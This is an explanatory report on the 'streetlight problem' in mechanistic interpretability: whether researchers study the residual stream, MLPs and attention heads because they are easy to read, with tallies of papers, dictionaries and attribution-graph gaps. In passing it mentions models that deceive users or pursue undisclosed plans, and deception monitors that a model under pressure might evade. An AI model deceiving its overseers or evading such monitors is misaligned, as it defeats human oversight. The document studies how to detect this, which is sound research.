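# The streetlight problem in choosing which model components to interpret

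## What is the streetlight problem, and which parts of a language model does it concern?

The streetlight problem is the worry that researchers study the parts of a neural network that are easy to read, while the computation that matters most happens elsewhere in the network. It arises in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings as well as its answers. Much of this research is done for safety. Researchers hope to catch a model that deceives its users, or pursues a plan it does not disclose, by finding the computation responsible. They cannot examine every part of a large model, so they have to choose which parts to study.

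### The drunk and the lamp post

The name comes from an old joke. A policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a street lamp and asks whether he dropped them there. The drunk says he dropped them in the park, but the light is better here. In *Joke*, a post to a mailing list on American English, the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2013) gave the earliest printed version he knew of, from the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In it, a man has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue and is searching for it in Copley Square.

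The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into the philosophy of science in 1964, in *The Conduct of Inquiry*, a book on method in the behavioural sciences. He called it the principle of the drunkard's search. Kaplan first applied it to other philosophers, who he thought refined an idealised logic of science because it was tractable and neglected the reasoning that working scientists use. He then made the same criticism of behavioural science. The book pairs the principle with what Kaplan named the law of the instrument, that a small boy given a hammer will find that everything he meets needs pounding. Noam Chomsky has used the joke to make nearly the opposite point, that it fairly describes how science has to work, since science "has no other choice".

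Interpretability researchers have mostly used the phrase to describe their choice of tasks and models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, applies the term "streetlight interpretability" to cherry-picked results from toy models, and credits it to a 2023 critique by Stephen Casper. Some researchers have applied it to their own work. The team that worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, picks the right name to finish a sentence said it had chosen the task largely because it was crisp and algorithmic. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures* (2026), most of the field's successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

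A narrower version of the complaint is that interpretability researchers search in the wrong places inside a single model. The joke fits this version imperfectly, because the drunk knows that the keys fell in the park, while researchers do not know where in a model the computation behind, say, a lie takes place. Anyone who accuses them of searching in the wrong place therefore has to give evidence about the right one.

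### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then computes a probability for every possible next token from the vector at the last position.

The running vector at each token position has the name *residual stream*. Each layer holds two kinds of component, a set of attention heads and then an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). Neither replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, unroll this into a sum:

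$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big), \qquad h'_k = h_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1})$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the raw token, and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, for any one input, roughly reweights the terms.

Because the contributions add, a researcher can measure how much each component contributed. Whatever a component has written by layer $\ell$ is still in $h_\ell$, mixed with everything else, unless a later component cancels it. But each term in the sum is a nonlinear function of all the terms before it, so the sum shows exactly what each component wrote without explaining why.

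An MLP processes each token position without access to the others. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length: $\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts.

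Attention heads carry information between positions. For the current position $t$, a head scores every position $t'$ up to and including $t$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it copies from those positions:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{h_t^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,h_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h_t = \sum_{t'\le t} A_{t,t'}\;W_O W_V\,h_{t'}$$

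An attention head's four learned matrices act only in pairs. The product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats these two products as the units through which a head reads from and writes to the residual stream.

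Which half of an attention head is easier to study depends on the question. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the QK circuit the legible half because anyone can plot the attention weights and see where the head attended. It calls the OV circuit the opaque half because that circuit moves a dense vector whose coordinates have no names. This is right about where the head attended, but the plot doesn't explain why it attended there, because it doesn't show what the QK circuit matched at the two positions to produce a high score.

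Induction, the standard worked example in this literature, shows how studying one circuit alone can miss most of a mechanism. Given the text A B C A B, a model ought to predict C. In a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs, a head in the first layer writes information about the previous token onto each position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the final B, a head in the second layer gives that position a high attention score, attends to C and copies it forward. A researcher who studied only the second head's OV circuit would correctly find that it copies tokens, but this would explain very little, because the head locates C by matching its QK circuit to what the first-layer head wrote.

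### The tools and what each one reads

In this report, a *site* is any place in a model where a researcher can read or change activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. The residual stream after layer 12 is a site, and so is the output of a single attention head.

Most tools are designed to find *features*. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers treat as representing one concept, and projecting the activations onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues use a broader definition that includes curved structures, but they also require that changing the feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept. They point out that most of the research focuses on concepts people already have words for, which is another instance of the streetlight problem.

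*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a model stores many more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. It would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. It remains a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond this way even though there were no more features than neurons.

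Researchers usually separate overlapping features like these with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations from one site. It encodes an activation $h$ as a long list $z$ with few nonzero entries, then rebuilds $h$ from that list. Training minimizes a loss of the form $\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $D$ is the decoder. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding $h$, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry in $z$ is a candidate feature.

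An SAE describes activations at one point in the model. A *transcoder* uses the same kind of sparse list to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it approximates a step of computation. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature that reads from the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers use transcoders to draw an *attribution graph*, which maps, for a single prompt, which features influenced other features and the output. Any part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct appears in the graph as an *error node*, an input with no explanation. The method also keeps the attention patterns fixed from the model's original run, so the graph describes the computation given those patterns.

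A *probe* is a simpler tool. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to distinguish between, for instance, activations from honest and dishonest answers. Success shows that the information is present at that site, but not that the model uses it.

*Activation patching* is the standard test of use. Take the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should finish with "Mary". The researcher runs the model on it, and then on a variant with a third name in place of the second "John", so that no single completion is right. Then comes a third run, on the original sentence but with the output of one head swapped for its value from the variant. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" collapses, that head mattered. In symbols, the effect of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

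$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $M$ is the chosen measure of behaviour and $\tilde h_S$ the substituted activations. The result depends on what the researcher substitutes. A refinement, path patching, swaps the signal along one connection between two components and leaves the rest alone. Any attempt to say which sites carry or produce a behaviour, by this or another method, counts as *localization*. When the answer takes the form of a set of components and the connections between them, researchers call it a *circuit*.

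### How many places there are to look

Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, is small by present standards. It has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. The heads are not fully independent, because groups of four share their keys and values, and many recent models use similar sharing. Each layer also has an MLP with 14,336 neurons, for a total of about 459,000.

The model has 1,088 sites at every token position, counting only the head outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream after each layer. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore has more than a million sites, and the heads produce about 512 million attention weights on it. These counts leave out interactions between components. There are about 508,000 pairs made up of a head in one layer and a head in a later one, and as the induction example shows, the pair may be what needs explaining.

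The most literal automated search for circuits is impractical here because it runs the model again for each connection it tests. Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. This weakens the case that researchers can study only the components they happened to pick. But somebody must first supply a behaviour to measure and pairs of prompts that isolate it, which is easy for filling in a missing name and much harder for an intention to deceive. A connection's high score also doesn't show what passes along it. For that, researchers need something like a dictionary of features, which takes a lot of computing time to train. Barez and colleagues give a figure of roughly 3,844 hours on H100 graphics processors to train a set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model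 of about the same size as Meta's. Those transcoders cover the MLPs but not the attention patterns.

So a choice is unavoidable. That much is common ground between people who press the streetlight charge and people who reject it.

### Three claims inside one charge

The charge bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

1. *Concentration*: interpretability effort clusters at a few kinds of site, and it does so because those sites are easy to study.
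2. *Displacement*: much of the computation behind safety-relevant behaviour, such as deception or planning, happens at other sites, or in interactions that no single site reveals.
3. *Harm*: because of this gap, researchers draw wrong conclusions about models or build safeguards that fail.

The easiest part of the claim to check is whether research is concentrated on a few parts of the model. One can count papers, probes and published dictionaries by the part they address. A lopsided count would only partly support the claim, which is also about why researchers chose those parts. If they had searched the whole model first and then settled on the residual stream because of what they found, the count would look the same and the criticism would be unfair. An even spread of work across MLPs, attention patterns and cross-layer interactions would contradict the claim. Some concentration is also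 reasonable. The residual stream is the sum of everything upstream, so a researcher who can read only one thing has a decent reason to choose it.

Displacement is harder to test, and most of the disagreement is about it. The best evidence for it would be a behaviour that changes when researchers intervene on a neglected site and that their account of the popular sites cannot explain. Evidence against it would be a swap at a popular site that transfers the whole behaviour for many kinds of prompt. Researchers usually find only partial success. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance, but that figure doesn't show whether the remainder is noise or the part that matters for safety.

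Suppose a probe on the residual stream after layer 20 detects that an answer is false. This is evidence that the information is accessible at a popular site, but it does not show where the model computed it, which may have been in heads at layer 12. Finding one way to control a behaviour also does not rule out others. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, the behaviour of declining a harmful request. Researchers can switch refusal on and off with a single direction in the residual stream, but the model may also represent it in ways that nobody has identified. Finally, a computation may be spread so widely across the model that no choice of site would have been right. That would be a problem for localization in general, but it would not show that researchers had chosen the wrong site.

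The claim of harm does not follow automatically from the other two. A monitor that reads the residual stream might catch deception well even if its designers misunderstand the mechanism. The claim gains support if monitors at convenient sites miss cases that monitors elsewhere catch, or if an explanation built from convenient components wrongly predicts how a model will behave in new conditions. It loses support if monitors at convenient sites do as well as any others, including against a model under pressure to evade them. A failed safeguard is weak evidence on its own, because safeguards can fail even when their designers have studied the right components. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may be unable to control a behaviour even after they have correctly identified its mechanism and confirmed it by intervention, in part because other components can compensate when one is knocked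 out.

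## Where has interpretability effort gone, and what made those places easy?

Researchers have shifted their focus several times, so a claim that effort is concentrated in one place needs a date. In the mid-2010s they focused on single neurons. Barez and colleagues describe researchers manually inspecting recurrent networks, the usual language models before transformers, and finding neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Between 2016 and 2019 many switched to probing whole layers, testing whether a classifier could recover properties such as a word's syntactic category or the sentence's length from a layer's activations.

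### When attention was under the light

Attention heads, part of the transformer architecture introduced in 2017, were easy to inspect because researchers could plot which words each head attended to, and the plots often made sense. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, describes a 2019 study of BERT, an early transformer from Google. Some of BERT's heads attended to the direct objects of verbs, others to the determiners of nouns or the objects of prepositions, and they identified these relations with over 75 per cent accuracy.

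Researchers soon disputed whether such plots explained anything. In 2019, Jain and Wallace, and separately Serrano and Smith, tested attention weights as explanations. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), this work showed that one could alter an attention pattern drastically without changing the prediction, and that tokens with high weights did not always matter causally. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered the same year that finding a second pattern with the same prediction does not show that the first explains nothing. Their objection is fair, but after the dispute, researchers treated attention plots as a source of hypotheses that needed other evidence. Those who kept studying heads began to test them by intervention, removing a head or changing its output to see how the model's behavior changed.

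The field was not neglecting attention in 2022. Much of its best-known work came out of studying attention, including induction heads and the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to finish a sentence with the right name. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) lists further types of attention head, such as successor heads, which handle ordered sequences, and describes what their plots look like. Induction heads appear as diagonal lines, and heads that attend to rare tokens appear as vertical stripes.

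Researchers then focused less on attention heads, partly because most heads turned out to do several jobs. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90 per cent have multiple unrelated roles. Sparse autoencoders offered smaller units that each seemed to mean one thing. Researchers had already trained them on MLPs and the residual stream, and Kissane and colleagues extended them to attention outputs in June 2024. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe the wider change as a gradual shift from finding circuits towards analysing representations and features.

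*From Concepts to Components* (2025) disagrees with this history. It holds that researchers who trace behaviours to parts of a transformer have mostly traced them to neurons, and that heads have been studied comparatively little. That may be true of work on locating concepts, but in the broader sample discussed below, neurons and heads have received almost equal attention.

### What the large dictionaries cover

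Training a full set of dictionaries takes a lot of computing power, so most researchers outside the large companies use sets that others have published. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 to cover Google's Gemma 2 models. They noted that earlier work on modern models had normally used the residual stream at a single layer. Two later projects aimed for similar breadth. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covered Llama-3.1-8B with 256 dictionaries, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covered five sizes of Gemma 3.

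| Model | Sites with dictionaries | Layers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream | One, in the middle | He and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | Residual stream | One, five-sixths of the way through | He and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | All | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 27B, and the chat-tuned 9B | Residual stream | Three, near a quarter, half and three-quarters depth | Lieberum and colleagues |
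| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream, plus transcoders | All 32 | He and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream, plus transcoders | All | McDougall and colleagues |

Researchers do build tools for attention, and since August 2024 anyone has been able to download a dictionary for the attention output of every layer in a capable small model. But coverage is still uneven. In both Gemma Scope releases, the widest dictionaries, with about a million features, exist only for the residual stream. The Gemma Scope 2 team recommends residual-stream dictionaries from a subset of layers to people looking for features connected to behavioural traits.

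The attention dictionaries also cover only what the heads output. None of these releases lists a dictionary for the attention patterns themselves.

Coverage is thinner still for anything that spans layers. A cross-layer transcoder needs a decoder for every pair of an earlier and a later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. They trained crosscoders, dictionaries that span several layers, for all five model sizes, using four layers of each model. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one of the chat models, lists the residual stream as the site for the crosscoders.

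Open tools for circuit tracing, the drawing of attribution graphs, have a narrower base. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) used public per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen 3, and public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds its circuits from the Qwen 3 set, reports 163,840 features per transcoder. All of these transcoders stand in for MLPs. According to McDougall and colleagues, transcoders are technically attractive because freezing the attention patterns makes the direct connections between two transcoder features linear and easy to trace. Anthropic's researchers, who developed the method, chose case studies in which attention patterns mattered little.

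### Papers and probes

Published dictionaries show what researchers can easily study, which may differ from what they do study. No one seems to have made a proper count of interpretability papers by site. The nearest thing is an appendix by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing a model's internal mechanisms. They tag each paper with its main object of study, and a hand tally of the tags gives these figures for about 233 papers:

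| Main object | All papers | Safety and reliability | Knowledge management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 84 | 19 | 7 |
| Attention and MLPs together | 37 | 0 | 12 |
| Attention | 36 | 3 | 8 |
| Neurons | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| SAE features | 18 | 7 | 4 |
| MLPs | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Token embeddings | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 233 | 35 | 41 |

The residual stream is the most studied component, accounting for 36 per cent of the whole sample. Among safety papers, more than half work on the residual stream and fewer than one in ten on attention. But attention is involved in 20 of the 41 papers on how models store and recall facts. Researchers have therefore studied attention heads far more when they wanted to know how a model looks something up than when the subject was refusal, truthfulness or harmful output.

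Probing is more concentrated still. Of the 27 papers whose main method for finding a site is a probe, 23 probe the residual stream.

The sample has obvious weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues searched for papers using keywords including "Neuron", "Circuit" and "Sparse Autoencoder", and gave each paper one main tag even if it examined several sites. An SAE feature can itself come from the residual stream, so the table may understate the residual stream's lead. The survey also leans towards papers that intervene on models, and researchers favour the residual stream for interventions for reasons unrelated to where a behaviour originates. The contrast between the safety and knowledge papers is large enough that it would probably remain in a better count, though the exact percentages might change.

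### Middle layers, not final ones

Researchers have mostly not favoured the final layers, even though the model is closest to producing its answer there. When Lieberum and colleagues trained extra dictionary sizes at a single layer, they chose layer 12 of 26 in the smaller model and layer 20 of 42 in the larger. McDougall and colleagues gave their fullest treatment to layers at 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of depth. The main exception is the GPT-4 dictionaries, which are five-sixths of the way through the model.

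The usual reason for choosing middle layers fits the streetlight criticism rather well. *Chessformer* (2026), which trains a cross-layer transcoder on two middle layers of a chess-playing transformer, calls it "common practice" to work at medium depth because the representations there are often the most interpretable. It also cites limited computing power. Neither reason concerns where the model performs the computation that a researcher wants to explain.

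### Why one vector at a time is easy

A residual-stream site gives the researcher one vector of fixed length for each token, however long the text is. A probe or a sparse autoencoder takes one such vector as its only input, so researchers can shuffle the vectors when training dictionaries. Lieberum et al. shuffled their stored activations in buckets of about a million, so that each training batch mixed positions from unrelated texts. He et al. also shuffled theirs, because activations from the same document tend to be highly correlated. Shuffling works for transcoders too, since MLPs don't mix positions. It would ruin a data set of attention patterns, because these exist only between positions in the same text.

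The residual stream is also easy to translate into words. At its last step a transformer multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has a row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next token. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix early. *Head Pursuit* (2025) describes it as projecting a single residual-stream vector onto the vocabulary directions to approximate the model's output at an intermediate layer. Because each component adds its output to the stream, the final scores also split into one contribution per component:

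$$W_U h_L = W_U h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{Attn}_k + W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}_k\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, and the formula again leaves out normalisation. The method requires no training and applies to anything written to the stream, including the output of a single head. It doesn't apply to an attention weight, which is a number relating two positions and has no direction in the vocabulary.

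Storage affects which components are easy to study. Activations for eight billion tokens from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing them for weeks was typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them. Attention patterns take more space, and the space per token grows with the length of the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a residual-stream vector has 4,096 entries. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the length He and colleagues used, the 32 heads of one layer produce an average of about 16,400 attention weights per position, and in a text of 100,000 tokens the average is 1.6 million. A researcher could recompute the weights from stored residual vectors, but would have to keep each text's vectors together and in order.

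Intervening on the residual stream is also simple. Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector to the stream while the model runs, and 16 of the 19 residual-stream papers in the safety group use this kind of vector arithmetic.

The residual stream is popular partly because it is convenient and partly because anything that later layers use has to pass through it. The second reason also makes it harder to replace with a dictionary than MLP or attention outputs. When Lieberum and colleagues substituted each dictionary's reconstruction for the real activations, the residual-stream reconstructions consistently damaged the model's predictions more than the other two did, although all three left roughly the same share of variance unexplained.

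Attention heads have few of these advantages. The score that decides whether a head attends from position $t$ to position $t'$ depends on two vectors at once. Suppose a dictionary writes the first as a sum of features $d_i$ with strengths $z_i$, and the second as a sum of features $d_j$ with strengths $z'_j$. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the score is then

$$h_t^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K h_{t'} \approx \sum_i \sum_j z_i\,z'_j\;\, d_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_j$$

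With 50 active features at each position, the attention score for one head and one pair of positions has 2,500 terms. The softmax then makes the attention weight depend on the scores of the other positions too. This covers only the QK circuit.

A single function can also be spread across many heads. According to Draye and colleagues, dozens of attention components can modulate a single link between two features in an attribution graph. They also describe a toy transformer that had learned to add two-digit numbers. Although the task is trivial, the model had spread information about each token across all the positions in the sum, and its attention patterns were very hard to interpret.

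### The critics and the replies

The phrase "streetlight interpretability" comes from the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a 2023 series of blog posts in which Stephen Casper accused mechanistic researchers in AI safety of cherry-picking. One of his examples was a well-known article on feature visualisation, a technique that generates images to excite a chosen neuron. The article led with unusually clear pictures, whereas neurons picked at random from a deep layer typically give much murkier ones. Casper also objected that researchers studied toy tasks without explaining why they had picked them. He argued that nobody needs a neural network for a task whose algorithm a person can easily guess, and that success on such a task reveals little about the failures that matter in advanced systems. He added that the work depended on a lot of expert labour and had produced few tools that engineers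 could use.

One reader objected in the comments that the visualisation article had given a reason for its method, which was that neurons can respond to similar photographs even when generated images show that they detect different things. Casper accepted that the images could supplement real examples, but said a test on practical tasks would have made a stronger case. Another reader thought his demand for automated analysis was too strict, and proposed that human labour need only grow much more slowly than the network.

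In a May 2023 podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked Casper why a basic science of neural networks would not be valuable if people were going to rely on them for important things. Casper agreed that it could be, but he worried about the balance of research. Most safety-minded interpretability research already aimed at basic understanding, and he saw no particularly remarkable progress from it since about 2017. He said applications would at least show whether the field was making progress.

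Casper's examples don't support the charge about sites, and some of them count against it. The papers he criticised include the main ones on induction heads, so he thought researchers had over-studied attention, among other things, in toy settings. Researchers have since partly answered his complaint about toy models by working on bigger ones, but this seems to have narrowed their choice of site. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and the largest Gemma 2 model cover only the residual stream, each at three layers or fewer.

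A contributor to an online forum on AI alignment later made a broader complaint, calling the tractable, well-funded part of AI safety research "streetlighting" almost by definition. The critic argued that interpretability researchers look inside models for things they already understand, when the hard part is to understand what they don't yet have concepts for. Defenders replied that perhaps only a hundred to a thousand people worked on interpretability full time, so many questions had not yet been studied, and that the field was moving towards the harder ones. The critic answered that postponing the hard questions is itself streetlighting. The Google DeepMind team has since embraced tractability, and its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes measurable progress on proxy tasks an explicit aim.

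Another reply in the same exchange was that no topic is under a streetlight until someone builds one there. Work on attention partly supports this. About two months after Kissane and colleagues showed that dictionaries work on attention outputs, such dictionaries were public for every layer of two models. Attention patterns have taken longer. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, an attempt to find recurring patterns across tasks and models without a person inspecting each head, dates from April 2026.

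## What is missed when attention patterns are left unexplained?

Anthropic's attribution graphs give the best-documented answer, because their designers deliberately left out attention patterns and then published examples of what the graphs missed as a result. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes the method and applies it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

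### Building an attribution graph

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to predict the outputs of all the model's MLPs. It is an imperfect copy. When Ameisen and colleagues put their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model in place of the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts, although these left out the ones on which the model was most confident. They therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt they want to explain:

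1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP.
2. They replace each MLP with the transcoder's active features and add whatever the transcoder got wrong as an error node, so that the copy's output matches the original exactly.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the recorded values, then compute how strongly each active feature pushes each later feature and the output.
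4. They prune the graph. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand.
5. They suppress or boost features in the original model and check whether its later features and output change as the graph predicts.

The strength of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

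$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source feature is, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route from it to the target, both directly along the residual stream and through the OV circuits of attention heads. The edges arriving at a feature add up to the input that determines whether it becomes active.

This addition works only because step 3 freezes the attention weights. An attention head multiplies what it copies by an attention weight, which is computed from the same activations using a product of two vectors and then a softmax. If the weights could vary, one feature's contribution would depend on which other features were present, and no single number would describe the edge. With the weights fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input.

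Ameisen and colleagues describe freezing attention patterns as a standard way to divide the problem into two parts: explaining what the model does given where its heads attend, and explaining why they attend there. The March 2025 graphs cover only the first part, because they include the OV circuits but leave out the QK circuits.

The gap appears even in the example that introduces the method. The prompt names an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by a bracket and the letter N, and the model completes the acronym with DAG. The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing where attention heads attend, an effect the graph cannot show.

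### Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question

For other prompts, the reason heads attended where they did is nearly the whole explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". These edges are accurate but explain very little, because they leave out the interesting fact that heads attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". Researchers had already worked out this mechanism, called induction, in much smaller models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a step backwards.

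The missing steps are harder to guess for a multiple-choice question than for induction. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question and to a feature that is active on text following option B, but it did not show how the model had settled on 1945. The researchers searched separately and found three features that were active on the correct option. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the researchers could only guess how attention heads used them.

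Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged choosing their case studies to avoid the problem of unexplained attention patterns, and wrote that in many other cases it made their graphs "essentially useless". They suspected that attention was the crux for a wide variety of prompts. This is a direct admission of a streetlight effect. Because the researchers picked prompts that suited the method, their successful graphs are poor evidence about how often the decisive step lies outside the attention patterns.

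### Taking the attention score apart

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) supplied much of the missing half. Its method uses the double sum given earlier, which splits an attention score into one term for each pair of features, one at the attending position (the query side) and one at the position it might attend to (the key side). The score can be split this way because it is *bilinear*, meaning linear in each of the two vectors. The features come from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. The method also includes a constant bias and the autoencoder's error on each side, so the terms add up exactly to the score, apart from the scaling factor. The researcher then lists the terms by size, and Kamath and colleagues call the result a *QK attribution*.

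A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that on the second "Aunt" a feature for "an aunt's or uncle's name comes next" has strength 2, and a feature for "a first name comes next" has strength 1. On "Sally", "name of an aunt or uncle" has strength 1 and "first name" has strength 2. The head's QK circuit gives the two aunt-related features a coefficient of 1.5, the two name-related features a coefficient of 0.5, and the mixed pairs zero. The score for "Sally" is

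$$(2\times 1\times 1.5) + (1\times 2\times 0.5) = 3 + 1 = 4$$

Suppose the text also mentions a friend called Tom, whose name has only the "first name" feature, again at strength 2. Tom's score is 1. The word "loved" has neither feature and scores 0. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives the first row of this table:

| Case | Score of "Sally" | Weight on "Sally" | Weight on "Tom" | Weight on "loved" | Weight on "Joe" |
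|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 4 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | – |
| Without the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" | 1 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | – |
| With an Uncle Joe added to the text | 4 | 48.4% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 48.4% |

The attribution in the second row is useful because it traces three-quarters of the score to one pair of features and predicts that removing the feature on "Sally" will leave the head with no preference between Sally and Tom.

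In the third row, Joe has the same features as Sally, so the weight on "Sally" drops by almost half even though every term in her score is unchanged. An account of one position's score misses this because positions compete through the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can also compute attributions for the other positions, but somebody has to inspect them by hand to find the ones that matter.

A list of the largest terms in an attention score can also mislead, because a large term may have no effect on where the head attends. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each query and each key into an average part and a token-specific part, which divides the score into four terms. If the average key is the same at every position, the two terms that contain it add the same amount to every position's score, and the softmax cancels them. The same is true of any term that pairs a query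 feature with a constant key-side bias.

### Which heads carried the edge?

A QK attribution explains one head at one pair of positions, so the researcher also needs to know which heads matter. This is very hard to work out in the March graphs, because an edge between features several layers apart includes every route through the heads in between. At each layer the signal can pass through one of the $H$ heads or skip them all, so $L$ layers allow $(H+1)^L$ routes, even before counting the token positions a route could visit. With 32 heads per layer, two layers give 1,089 routes and ten give about $1.5\times10^{15}$.

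Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. They then calculate a *head loading*, the amount that each head contributes to the edge:

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}W_O W_V\,v_s\big)\,A_{t,s}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, and $A_{t,s}$ is the head's attention weight between their positions. If the "Sally" feature has strength 3, the target feature has strength 2 and the OV term is 0.5, the loading in the original text is $3\times2\times0.5\times0.936$, or about 2.8. The March method would have treated the attention weight, 0.936, as given.

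The extra features come from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which do not replace the MLPs as transcoders do. The steps through the MLPs are therefore no longer linear, and an attribution may hold only for the prompt that produced it. Kamath and colleagues accepted this limitation because the alternatives they tried, which put features on the attention layers, left larger errors.

### What the repaired graphs contain

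On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that mattered attended to any name, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. These heads made up between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" only in the input to these heads' QK circuits, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. They got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of the rest, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

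For the multiple-choice question, the attributions partly supported the earlier conjecture. The heads generally tended to attend to text carrying the "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues checked this by weakening those features on option B and adding them to A or C. They still could not explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the relevant inputs.

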